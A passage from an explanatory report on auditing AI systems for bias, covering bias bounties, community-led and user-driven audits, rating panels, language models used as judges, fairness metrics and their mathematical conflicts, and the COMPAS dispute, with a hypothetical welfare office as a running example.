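| Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit, 2022 | Building a model to label artificial faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Biased answers from a language model | $24,000 |
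| Bugcrowd, a security platform, 2024 | Customers' language models, in private contests | Varies with the biases found |
| Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, 2024 | Three contests, on harmful chatbot answers, extremist images and sites for planting trees | $9,900 to $10,000 per contest |

All five organisers were in the United States, though the search was only in English. The search found only one company, Twitter, that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. Several of the contests asked entrants to build a model or analyse a dataset, rather than asking the public to look for harm in a system they use.

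The Department of Defense opened its contest for finding AI bias to the US public and required no coding experience. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings went through to the main round, according to securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The winner, a security professional, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Across the programmes, most winners had quantitative backgrounds, so opening a contest to everyone doesn't by itself bring in the people a system harms.

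Bounties have continued on a small scale. Humane Intelligence's *Programs and services* lists a contest from October and November 2025 on how well video-conferencing platforms serve neurodivergent people. Entrants could choose a design track or a machine-learning track, and the prize pool was $6,000 (Humane Intelligence, 2025). Universities have held similar events for their own members. Penn State CSRAI's *Bias-a-thon*, for example, describes a four-day contest in 2023 that paid a top prize of $1,000.

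Organisers also have to sort good reports from bad ones. Larger prizes attract more people, some of whom will submit weak claims after only a quick look. Kucenko and colleagues describe a proposal by Globus-Harris and colleagues that would automate part of the checking. An entrant submits a description of a group of people for whom a model performs badly and a better model for that group. The organiser then tests both on data the entrant has not seen. The payment can depend on the size of the group and how much the new model improves results for it.

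That rule repeats the problem with Twitter's scoring. Cutting the error rate by ten percentage points for a group that makes up 10 per cent of cases lowers the overall error rate by one point. The same improvement for a group of 1 per cent lowers it by a tenth of a point. An organiser that pays by overall improvement would therefore value the second finding at a tenth of the first. The method also can't detect harm to people who are missing from the data.

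### Audits led by communities

A community-led audit lets the people affected choose what to examine, whereas in a bounty the organiser chooses. A welfare office might want opinions on its chatbot, while claimants might be far more worried about a program that selects them for fraud investigations.

Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, argue that auditors have too much power when they alone decide which concerns are relevant. They want audits to let the public debate the institution that uses an algorithm as well as the algorithm. A claimant could then ask why the office scores people for fraud at all, a decision that auditors take for granted if they only test the score's accuracy.

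The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, has developed a method along these lines. In its *Community-led AI Audits*, the first step is to choose a system based on what community members report, such as unfair loan rejections. The auditors then work without access to the system's internals. Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) lists the techniques from an Eticas guide, including automatically collecting a system's public outputs, testing it with bots and interviewing people about their experiences.

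Eticas has also audited RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia has used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Prisoners are unlikely to be invited to a bias bounty, so outside pressure may be the only way to start such an audit. However, auditors working from outside can document what happens to people but may not be able to tell whether the model, the data or the staff caused it. Much of the case for the method also comes from Eticas, which has an interest in promoting it.

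### Using reports to hold an organisation to account

Complaints from users can prompt an investigation by a body with the power to demand answers. In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known software developer, complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers described similar experiences. Within days, New York's financial regulator said it would investigate Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Hansson had failed to get an explanation from customer service, but the bank had to give one to the regulator. About a year and a half later, the regulator found no unlawful discrimination against women.

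Companies can object, often correctly, that people who complain are not representative. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets from four audits, including those of Apple Card and Twitter's image cropping, and found that the vast majority of participants posted only once. The welfare office can't use a count of such posts to estimate what share of applicants its chatbot discourages. But a single conversation that the office can reproduce proves that the fault exists, whoever reports it. The office can then measure how often the fault occurs in a representative sample. Where people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, it can put the question to a structured panel.

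A campaign or a competitor could also flood the office with coordinated reports. In the Apple Card case, the account that posted most often was a bot that combined news headlines. Verification deals with much of this problem, because repeating the test exposes a false report however many copies arrive. Coordination can also be useful, as it was when Twitter users tested each other's explanations. A fault may be real even if users provoked it deliberately. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to post racist and misogynistic messages after Twitter users interacted with it in ways its developers had not foreseen, and Microsoft shut it down after less than a day on the site.

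The work is often unpaid, and it falls heavily on people who already face discrimination. They may have to read abusive material or disclose something private, such as their sexual orientation. Prizes help only the winners, whereas DeVos and colleagues paid participants $20 for an interview, $5 for each diary report up to $30, and $25 for a workshop, whether or not they found anything dramatic. The cap on diary payments limited the incentive to send in weak reports. Results from Kingsley and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives could do some of the work, though they will not notice everything the affected person would.

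Organisations can ignore what users find. From May 2020, users of Portrait AI, an app that redraws photos as paintings, complained that it turned people of colour into white people. The developer apologised in the app's description and promised to fix the problem soon, but had not done so when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. Users can publish their evidence or take it to a regulator, and Li and colleagues think posts that spread the news or express anger are especially important in getting a response. This favours newsworthy problems, so the welfare office could give other complaints a better chance by promising, before the review begins, to answer every report by a fixed date.

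## Asking a panel of people to judge the behaviour

Once the welfare office has a set of chatbot transcripts, it can ask a panel to judge them. Panel members read the answers the office gives them and say whether each one is acceptable, so they do not have to look for faults. This suits questions that the eligibility rules leave open, such as whether a warning about fraud penalties is fair advice or a way of scaring people off. The result depends on whom the office asks, what it shows them, whether they talk to each other and how it combines their judgements.

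### Whom to ask

The office could recruit a representative sample of the city's adults. Most of them would not be claiming benefits, so they would have to guess how an answer comes across to someone who needs the money.

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well people make this kind of guess. Their three studies had 3,249 participants in total. In the first two, participants rated who they would prefer to decide a benefit claim, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely an AI program). The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. Some participants answered for themselves, and others answered as they thought the other group would.

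| | US, 987 people | UK, 1,462 people |
|---|---|---|
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Claimants' willingness to accept AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not statistically significant) |

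The UK participants earned a small bonus for each guess within five points of the other group's average, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the errors. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim soon. The gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, but in both countries non-claimants overestimated how comfortable claimants were with AI.

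In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed and accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion represents everyone with a stake.

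The office should therefore recruit enough claimants, including people who gave up on a claim, to report their answers separately. It is less clear which other characteristics matter. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which people's moral values, or their own rating behaviour, predicted their safety judgements better than their demographic group did. That information is expensive to collect, so age, sex and ethnicity remain useful substitutes, though they don't always make a difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, chose the preferable action in a range of scenarios, and their preferences were consistent across demographic groups.

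### What to show the panel

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to assess AI in public services. They recruited people online, showed them a three-minute video about AI bias and excluded anyone who then failed a short test. The 110 participants saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring tool. Each then assessed up to three of 13 written scenarios, such as a system that detects fraud in immigration applications or one that coordinates wind and solar power. They rated on a five-point scale how risky a mistake would be, picked the groups it might harm and said which group designers should focus on to limit bias.

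The participants rated some scenarios as riskier than others, giving immigration fraud detection an average risk of 4.34 and renewable energy 3.13. Jackson and colleagues compared these ratings with "expert-coded" severity scores, which they had assigned themselves, and found a statistically significant but weak relationship. Each step up the five-point severity scale went with a rise of 0.14 in perceived risk, or about half a point from the bottom of the scale to the top. The scenario that the researchers considered least severe, a tool for evaluating teaching materials, tied for second-riskiest among participants. Either the participants overestimated the danger or the researchers missed something, and the study has no independent standard for determining which.

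In 81.5 per cent of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers expected. But on average they named only about 52 per cent of the expected groups, and they often missed parents and age groups.

Jackson and colleagues also report a gap between recognising bias and prioritising it. Participants flagged veterans and parents as at risk more readily than they chose them as a priority for designers, and did the opposite for socioeconomic status. The evidence is thin, because the differences are smaller than statisticians usually treat as notable and the paper gives no overall test result. Participants also had to name the *most* important group when asked about priorities, so anyone who had flagged five groups would have had to leave most of them out.

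The wording of questions probably affected other answers too. Ninety per cent of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5 per cent agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and *not* consider those needs or well-being. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39 per cent agreed with both statements. The welfare office should try out its questions on a few people first.

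These participants judged descriptions of systems rather than running systems. A panel can learn from a description what a chatbot is for, but not that it answers a question about rent with three paragraphs on fraud. The office should show the panel real transcripts, including what the applicant wrote.

The office should also ask the panel about each quality separately. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across cultures, local raters judge whether a response is safe and, separately, whether it is culturally appropriate. They can answer "unsure" on safety, and they consult written standards in borderline cases. The office could likewise ask whether an answer is accurate, and then whether it would put the reader off applying.

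A random sample of transcripts lets the office estimate how often people object, but it may contain few answers that divide opinion. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm, criticises earlier datasets for not seeking out such cases. The office could add a batch of contested answers, provided it leaves them out of its estimate of the objection rate.

### How much people disagree

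Developers commonly ask three to five people to label each chatbot conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge all 350 conversations in a set, then removed 19 for poor-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The majority view differed from a safety expert's label in 34 per cent of conversations. In most of those, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the majority had called it safe. The people talking to the chatbot had deliberately provoked it, so ordinary conversations might cause less disagreement.

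Small panels are unreliable when opinion is divided. Suppose a third of claimants would object to an answer. If the office asks three claimants at random, there is a 30 per cent chance that none objects and a 26 per cent chance that at least two do. The same answer could pass unanimously or fail, depending only on who was on the panel.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate language model responses on qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. People who rated the same response differed in 85.3 per cent of cases. That figure counts any difference on a five-point scale, including between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it overstates how much they disagreed. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more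 emotionally aware than white participants did.

People in the same group disagreed too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity within the groups that Ali and colleagues examined was between 0.33 and 0.44. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which reanalyses the DICES ratings, infers the rules that each group seemed to apply. Some rules led to different verdicts, but others led to the same verdict for different reasons.

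Using experts instead of the public does not necessarily produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate.

### Combining the judgements

Suppose 100 people judge an answer that warns applicants about fraud. Eighty belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority, perhaps people writing in a second language. If 8 people in the majority (10 per cent) and 12 in the minority (60 per cent) object, the overall objection rate is 20 per cent.

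| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 20% object, so the answer passes if the limit is 25% | An answer that 20% of each group dislike gets the same result |
| Reporting by group | 10% and 60% object | Somebody still has to decide whether the answer passes |
| Veto if more than 30% of any group object | The answer fails | A few people can trigger the veto by chance in a small group |
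| Deliberation | Depends on the reasons people give | It takes time, and confident speakers can dominate |

Averaging people's preferences can disadvantage a minority across a series of decisions. Feffer and Heidari (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a mathematical model of two groups in which members of the same group have identical preferences. When the system averaged everyone's preferences, the minority won less than its proportional share of disputes, and its share fell further as the groups disagreed more. If people misreported their preferences to gain an advantage, either the model had no stable outcome of the kind they studied or the majority won every time.

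Reporting by group shows the minority's view, but a group of 20 gives an imprecise figure. If the 20 were a random sample, the true rate of objection in the minority could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. Small samples also make a veto unreliable. If only 20 per cent of a group would object, a random sample of 20 would still exceed the 30 per cent limit about 9 per cent of the time. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one would exceed it is 60 per cent. Sampling 60 people from a group reduces the risk for that group to about 2 per cent. The office can recruit extra people from small groups, and adjust the weights if it also wants a figure for the whole city.

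Discussion can reveal why people object, for example because an earlier letter used the same phrase before the office stopped their payments. Jackson and colleagues had people work alone, and list the lack of group discussion as a limitation. But if the minority's objections drop from 60 to 30 per cent after a discussion, the others may have persuaded the minority or just worn them down. Panel members should rate the answers privately before and after they talk, and the office should publish both sets of ratings with the reasons.

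Panels can also deliberate about the standard itself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a method that uses public deliberation to choose the written principles for training a model.

For the benefits chatbot, a sensible approach would be to report every result by group and let a veto trigger deliberation instead of an automatic fail. The office should keep the individual ratings, because it can't recover them from an average and they may help improve the chatbot. When Ali and colleagues trained models on their data, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using the majority vote.

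### Using a language model instead of a panel

A language model can judge thousands of transcripts for less than a panel costs. Whether it can replace the panel depends partly on the task the office gives it.

Models can be good at applying a written rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and six people checked whether chatbot responses broke specific rules. The model agreed with the human verdicts 86.7 per cent of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71, about the same as the kappa between the people.

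Correcting for chance agreement matters because most answers may be fine. If a model and a person each approve 95 per cent of answers at random, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that uncorrected figures can greatly overstate how consistent models are. It found that models agreed with each other less on safety, and especially on cultural sensitivity, than on more clear-cut criteria.

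*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what a group of people thinks. The researchers asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. On a second dataset, DICES, errors were larger for narrower or less common groups. Most models were also worse than people at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ over a comment.

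Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When not told whose view to take, the models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated people. The researchers then told them to answer as a member of a particular group. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind an office would normally use, this moved the results further from Black raters' actual judgements. These models seemed to exaggerate how far a group's ratings differ from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039.

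These results conflict less with those of Amin and colleagues than they might seem to. Estimating a group's average is easier than reproducing the spread of its opinions, and Occhipinti and colleagues tested fairly small models, with at most 70 billion parameters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that models told to answer as members of a group approximated human ratings, generally about as well for minorities as for dominant groups.

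None of these studies tested predictions about benefit claimants. The office could use a model to find transcripts that might divide opinion, then have claimants judge them and check the model's estimates against their answers. It should not count repeated answers from a model as extra panel members. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so relying on them can hide disagreement the office needs to know about. Even an accurate estimate would leave claimants without a say, and Amin and colleagues accept that some high-stakes decisions require the affected people themselves.

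### Whether approval makes behaviour ethical

If a panel approves an answer by a wide margin, the office knows that those people accept it. People disagree about whether this also shows that the answer is ethical.

Some researchers have proposed settling moral questions by vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a method that learns voters' preferences and combines them to decide new cases. The method used data from the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. One argument for voting is that people disagree about moral theories, so a fair procedure may be the best available way to decide. Ali and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who sees the central problem as finding fair processes for deciding whose values count.

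*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that preferences are facts about people, and that nobody can derive what is right from such facts alone. If a culture values members of an ethnic minority less, a summary of its preferences will include that prejudice. Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, summarises a similar argument by Génova and colleagues, who distinguish social customs from ethical norms and warn against programming machines to copy the majority.

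The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a vote as proof. It is weaker when a panel chooses between defensible options, such as a formal or a friendly tone, because people's preferences are then a good reason to pick one. The office should therefore decide in advance which questions are open to a vote. A panel can help decide how prominent a fraud warning should be, but it shouldn't be able to approve telling eligible immigrants not to apply.

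Approval from claimants is stronger evidence than approval from people with nothing at stake, but claimants who are used to curt letters may accept a curt chatbot because they expect nothing better. The office could show them a more helpful answer alongside the original before asking whether the original is good enough. It should also read the reasons for every objection, however few there are, because an answer that gives the wrong income limit is wrong even if only one panel member in 100 points it out.

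## Choosing a fairness metric

A panel that judges one answer at a time can miss unfairness that appears only when someone counts decisions across many people. Suppose the welfare office also runs a program that flags housing benefit claims that may contain a mistake large enough to change the payment. The office stops paying while it investigates, so a wrong flag can cost a claimant a month's rent. To check whether the program treats two groups alike, the office needs a fairness metric, a number that compares them. The same decisions can be fair by one metric and unfair by another.

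### Counting right and wrong flags

The office checks 2,000 claims by hand, including those the program did not flag. Half come from people who filled in the form in a second language and half from fluent writers.

| | Second-language claimants | Fluent claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Mistake, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| No mistake, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| No mistake, not flagged | 400 | 760 |

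The base rate, the share of claims that really contain a mistake, is 50 per cent for second-language claimants and 20 per cent for fluent ones. Four metrics can be calculated from these counts, and a gap between the two groups would give different people grounds for complaint depending on the metric.

| Metric | Calculation | Second-language | Fluent | Who would complain about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
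| Selection rate | Share of all claims that the program flags | 50% | 20% | Members of the group that the office investigates more |
| False positive rate | Share of claims without a mistake that it flags | 20% | 5% | People who filled in the form correctly and lost their payments anyway |
| True positive rate | Share of claims with a mistake that it flags | 80% | 80% | People whose mistakes it catches while missing similar ones in the other group |
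| False discovery rate | Share of flagged claims that have no mistake | 20% | 20% | Staff who rely on the flags, and people in the group whose flags are less reliable |

A second-language claimant who says that the program is four times as likely to flag a correct form from her as one from a fluent writer, and a vendor who replies that its flags are right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, can both be right. Among fluent claimants, the 40 wrong flags are 5 per cent of the 800 people with correct forms (the false positive rate), but 20 per cent of the 200 people with flags (the false discovery rate). The false positive rate is the one that matters to a claimant who knows that her form is correct, while an official who sees only the flag needs the false discovery rate.

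The selection rate is the easiest to calculate, because the office doesn't need to know which claims contain mistakes. Auditors often divide one group's selection rate by another's to get an impact ratio. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify when predicting crime. Equal rates can also hide unfair treatment, because a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*).

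The other three metrics depend on knowing which claims contain mistakes. An office that investigates only flagged claims never learns how many mistakes it missed, so it would also have to check a random sample of the rest.

Some programs produce a score instead of a flag. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 30 per cent have a mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, an official has a reason to treat two people from different groups differently even when they have the same score. A person whose group gets inflated scores could also complain.

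Calibration does not guarantee equal false discovery rates once the office picks a cut-off. Suppose it flags every claim that scores above 50 per cent. In one group, 100 of the flagged claims score 60 per cent and 100 score 90 per cent, so 25 per cent of the flags are wrong. In the other, 150 score 60 per cent and 50 score 90 per cent, so 32.5 per cent are wrong, although each score corresponds to the same probability in both groups.

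The meaning of "positive" also varies. A lender usually counts a good credit rating as the positive result, so a false positive is someone who gets a loan and can't repay it. Creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects then have the strongest complaint, and a gap in the true positive rate between groups would reveal the problem. Researchers call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", or "equalised odds" if the false positive rates are equal as well.

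Inconsistent names make fairness metrics easy to confuse. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 109 proposed metrics in *I think this is fair*, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Equal selection rates, for instance, are called both "demographic parity" and "statistical parity". *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) first uses these as two names for one definition, then describes them as separate goals that are rarely met at the same time. A test report should therefore print each metric's formula next to its name.

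### Comparing individuals

Equal rates for two groups do not show that a program treated any particular person fairly. Individual fairness requires the program to treat similar people similarly, so somebody has to decide which differences between people matter.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's result would be the same if a personal attribute were different. In the simplest check, the office changes "second language" to "fluent" on a claim and leaves everything else alone. This would miss a program that penalises spelling errors, because the spelling would stay the same. A stricter check also changes whatever the attribute influences. The office then needs a model of how language affects the rest of the form, and people can reasonably dispute that model.

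### Why the metrics conflict

The gap in false positive rates in the example follows from the other figures. Let *p* be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct (1 minus the false discovery rate).

In a group of *N* people, the program makes *N* × *p* × TPR correct flags. For each of these it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 80 per cent, that is one wrong flag for every four correct flags. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people without a mistake gives an identity that Chouldechova published:

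FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

- **Second-language claimants:** (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20
- **Fluent claimants:** (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

Only the base rate differs between the two lines. Chouldechova concludes that if two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, a program cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates for the two groups. The identity allows an exception for a program that never flags anyone wrongly, because both false positive rates are then zero. Another exception, of no practical use, is a program whose flags are all wrong.

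Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the property get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. To see this in the benefits example, let *y* be the average score of people with a mistake and *x* the average score of people without one. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so 0.5 = 0.5*y* + 0.5*x* for second-language claimants and 0.2 = 0.2*y* + 0.8*x* for fluent ones. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

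Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. Larger departures from the conditions leave more room to choose. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett study relaxed versions of calibration and equalised odds and how they relate.

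These theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but improving one measure does not always make another worse. If better data let the program catch 90 per cent of mistakes in both groups, with 90 per cent of flags correct, the false positive rates would fall to 10 and 2.5 per cent. Both groups would be better off, and the gap between these rates would halve from 15 percentage points to 7.5, although one rate would still be four times the other.

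The office can also change the base rates. Second-language claimants may make more mistakes because the form is confusing. If a clearer form cut their base rate from 50 to 30 per cent, and the TPR and PPV stayed at 80 per cent, their false positive rate would drop from 20 to about 9 per cent.

Equality between groups can also be a bad target. The office could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 120 more fluent claimants, which would raise their rate from 5 to 20 per cent. Only half of the flags in that group would then be correct, and no second-language claimant would benefit.

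### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, the reoffending score that Northpointe sold to courts. In 2016, ProPublica compared two people arrested for petty theft. A Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours got a risk score of 8 out of 10 and did not reoffend. A white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted armed robbery got a 3 and went on to commit grand theft.

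The statistical evidence came from Broward County in Florida. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters got the scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They treated a score of 5 or more as higher risk and, in most of the analysis, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

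| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that were correct (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe refused to disclose how it calculated the scores, saying that the method was proprietary.

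ProPublica's own tables contained the figures for both main arguments, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which figures mattered. Some critics also thought a cut-off score of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova found that a substantial gap in error rates remained at higher cut-offs.

Her equation explains why Northpointe's defence could not resolve ProPublica's complaint. Because base rates differed and the labels were about equally reliable for both groups, some gap in error rates was unavoidable. But the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap. In ProPublica's counts, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Black defendants' higher true positive rate multiplies this ratio by another 1.4, and their slightly more reliable labels reduce it by about 15 per cent, which brings it to 1.9.

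The base rates are open to question because they measure arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised a similar possibility about another risk score. Recalculating the metrics from the same arrest records cannot show whether this is happening.

Which error matters most also depends on what courts do with the score. Chouldechova shows that when higher-risk people get a fixed harsher penalty, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in how often each group is labelled higher-risk. If judges jailed everyone with that label for 30 days and released the rest, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the label led to help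 instead, such as drug treatment, the people with reason to complain would be those wrongly rated low risk. White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to be wrongly rated this way.

### Who should choose

Developers usually choose the fairness metric, if one is chosen at all. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. Only three reported using explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and 12 described limited or no evaluation of fairness, though some people fell into more than one of these categories. One interviewee called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", and 16 left it out of the decision when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines.

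Another interviewee thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent. The program in the benefits example would pass this test because it is right about 86 per cent of claims overall. However, its accuracy is 92 per cent for fluent claimants and 80 per cent for second-language claimants, and it wrongly flags second-language claimants at four times the rate of fluent ones.

Boufaied and colleagues recruited interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and some worked on systems such as wireless communication, where group metrics may matter less. The numbers are therefore a poor estimate of how common these practices are across the industry, but they show that a vendor's engineers may never have considered which metric to use.

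People affected by a system seem to want something different. Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people without AI expertise and analysed the choices of 26. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants examined a model that rated people's credit. They chose which personal features to check for unfairness, which metric to use for each and how much unfairness to tolerate.

The participants paired a feature with a metric 128 times. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, metrics of their own design 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is one of the measures experts use most. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. Participants also considered features that discrimination law does not protect, and 15 wanted to check whether having a telephone affected the result.

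For the most popular pairings of a feature with an existing metric, participants tolerated average deviations of about 3 to 6 per cent, whereas experts often allow 10 or 20. These figures are hard to compare, because a 5 per cent deviation means different things on different metrics. Participants also didn't have to give up a loan, or pay more for one, to get a stricter limit. Most were under 30 and had a degree.

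The researchers left out four people who judged fairness by what information the model should use instead of by its results. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) left more room for this view in a later study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, by asking 18 people to describe fairness in their own words before seeing any metrics. Researchers and a software tool then helped the participants turn their ideas into criteria a computer could check.

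The participants produced 47 criteria. Only 15 used an existing metric unchanged, while eight combined several and six were new measures of results. The other 18 were rules about the model's procedure, such as leaving out gender or giving credit history more weight than any other feature. Two participants combined demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, so its absence from the earlier study doesn't mean the public rejects it.

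Both studies were small and covered only credit, but they are good evidence that people without training can express detailed views on fairness. However, the rules people prefer might not always protect them. Ten of the 47 criteria required the developer to remove certain features. A model that isn't given gender can still infer it from other information, and the developer would struggle to detect this without recording gender.

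For the benefits program, claimants should help choose the metric, but they need to see what each choice would do. They can discuss the effects as numbers of cases without knowing the term "false positive rate". For example, if the law allowed a separate cut-off for second-language claimants, a higher one might reduce the wrong flags in that group from 100 to 50 but increase the missed mistakes from 100 to 200.

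The final decision should rest with someone the public can hold to account, such as the city council. The council should decide before it sees the test results and give its reasons, and the office should still publish the metrics the council did not choose. Amsterdam faced a similar choice with its own welfare screening.

### Turning politics into arithmetic

Critics object that fairness metrics reduce a political question to arithmetic. Citizens can reasonably disagree about whether to catch more mistakes or wrongly investigate fewer people, and setting a percentage as the pass mark can make this look like a decision for engineers. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

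In the COMPAS dispute, though, the arithmetic made the political question harder to avoid, because anyone defending the score had to explain why equally reliable labels mattered more than equal treatment of people who would not reoffend. Getting rid of the software wouldn't remove the conflict, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any method of assigning risk scores, including human judgement. If the welfare office went back to having caseworkers pick claims to investigate, they would face the same trade-off, and probably nobody would count their errors.

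Readers can see the choice only if the office publishes enough metrics. A vendor that reported only the false discovery rate for the benefits program could truthfully say it had found no gap between the groups.

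## Testing whether a measured gap is real

Even if the welfare office publishes every metric, a gap between two groups could be due to chance. A tool that treats men and women alike will still select slightly more of one than the other in most months. A tester therefore has to check whether the gap would probably persist with new people and whether it is large enough to matter. Hiring is a useful first example because US regulators have long used a numerical rule for it.

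### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The retailer's video screening tool passed 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, so its impact ratio for women was 21/30, or 0.70. New York City's law on hiring tools uses the same ratio.

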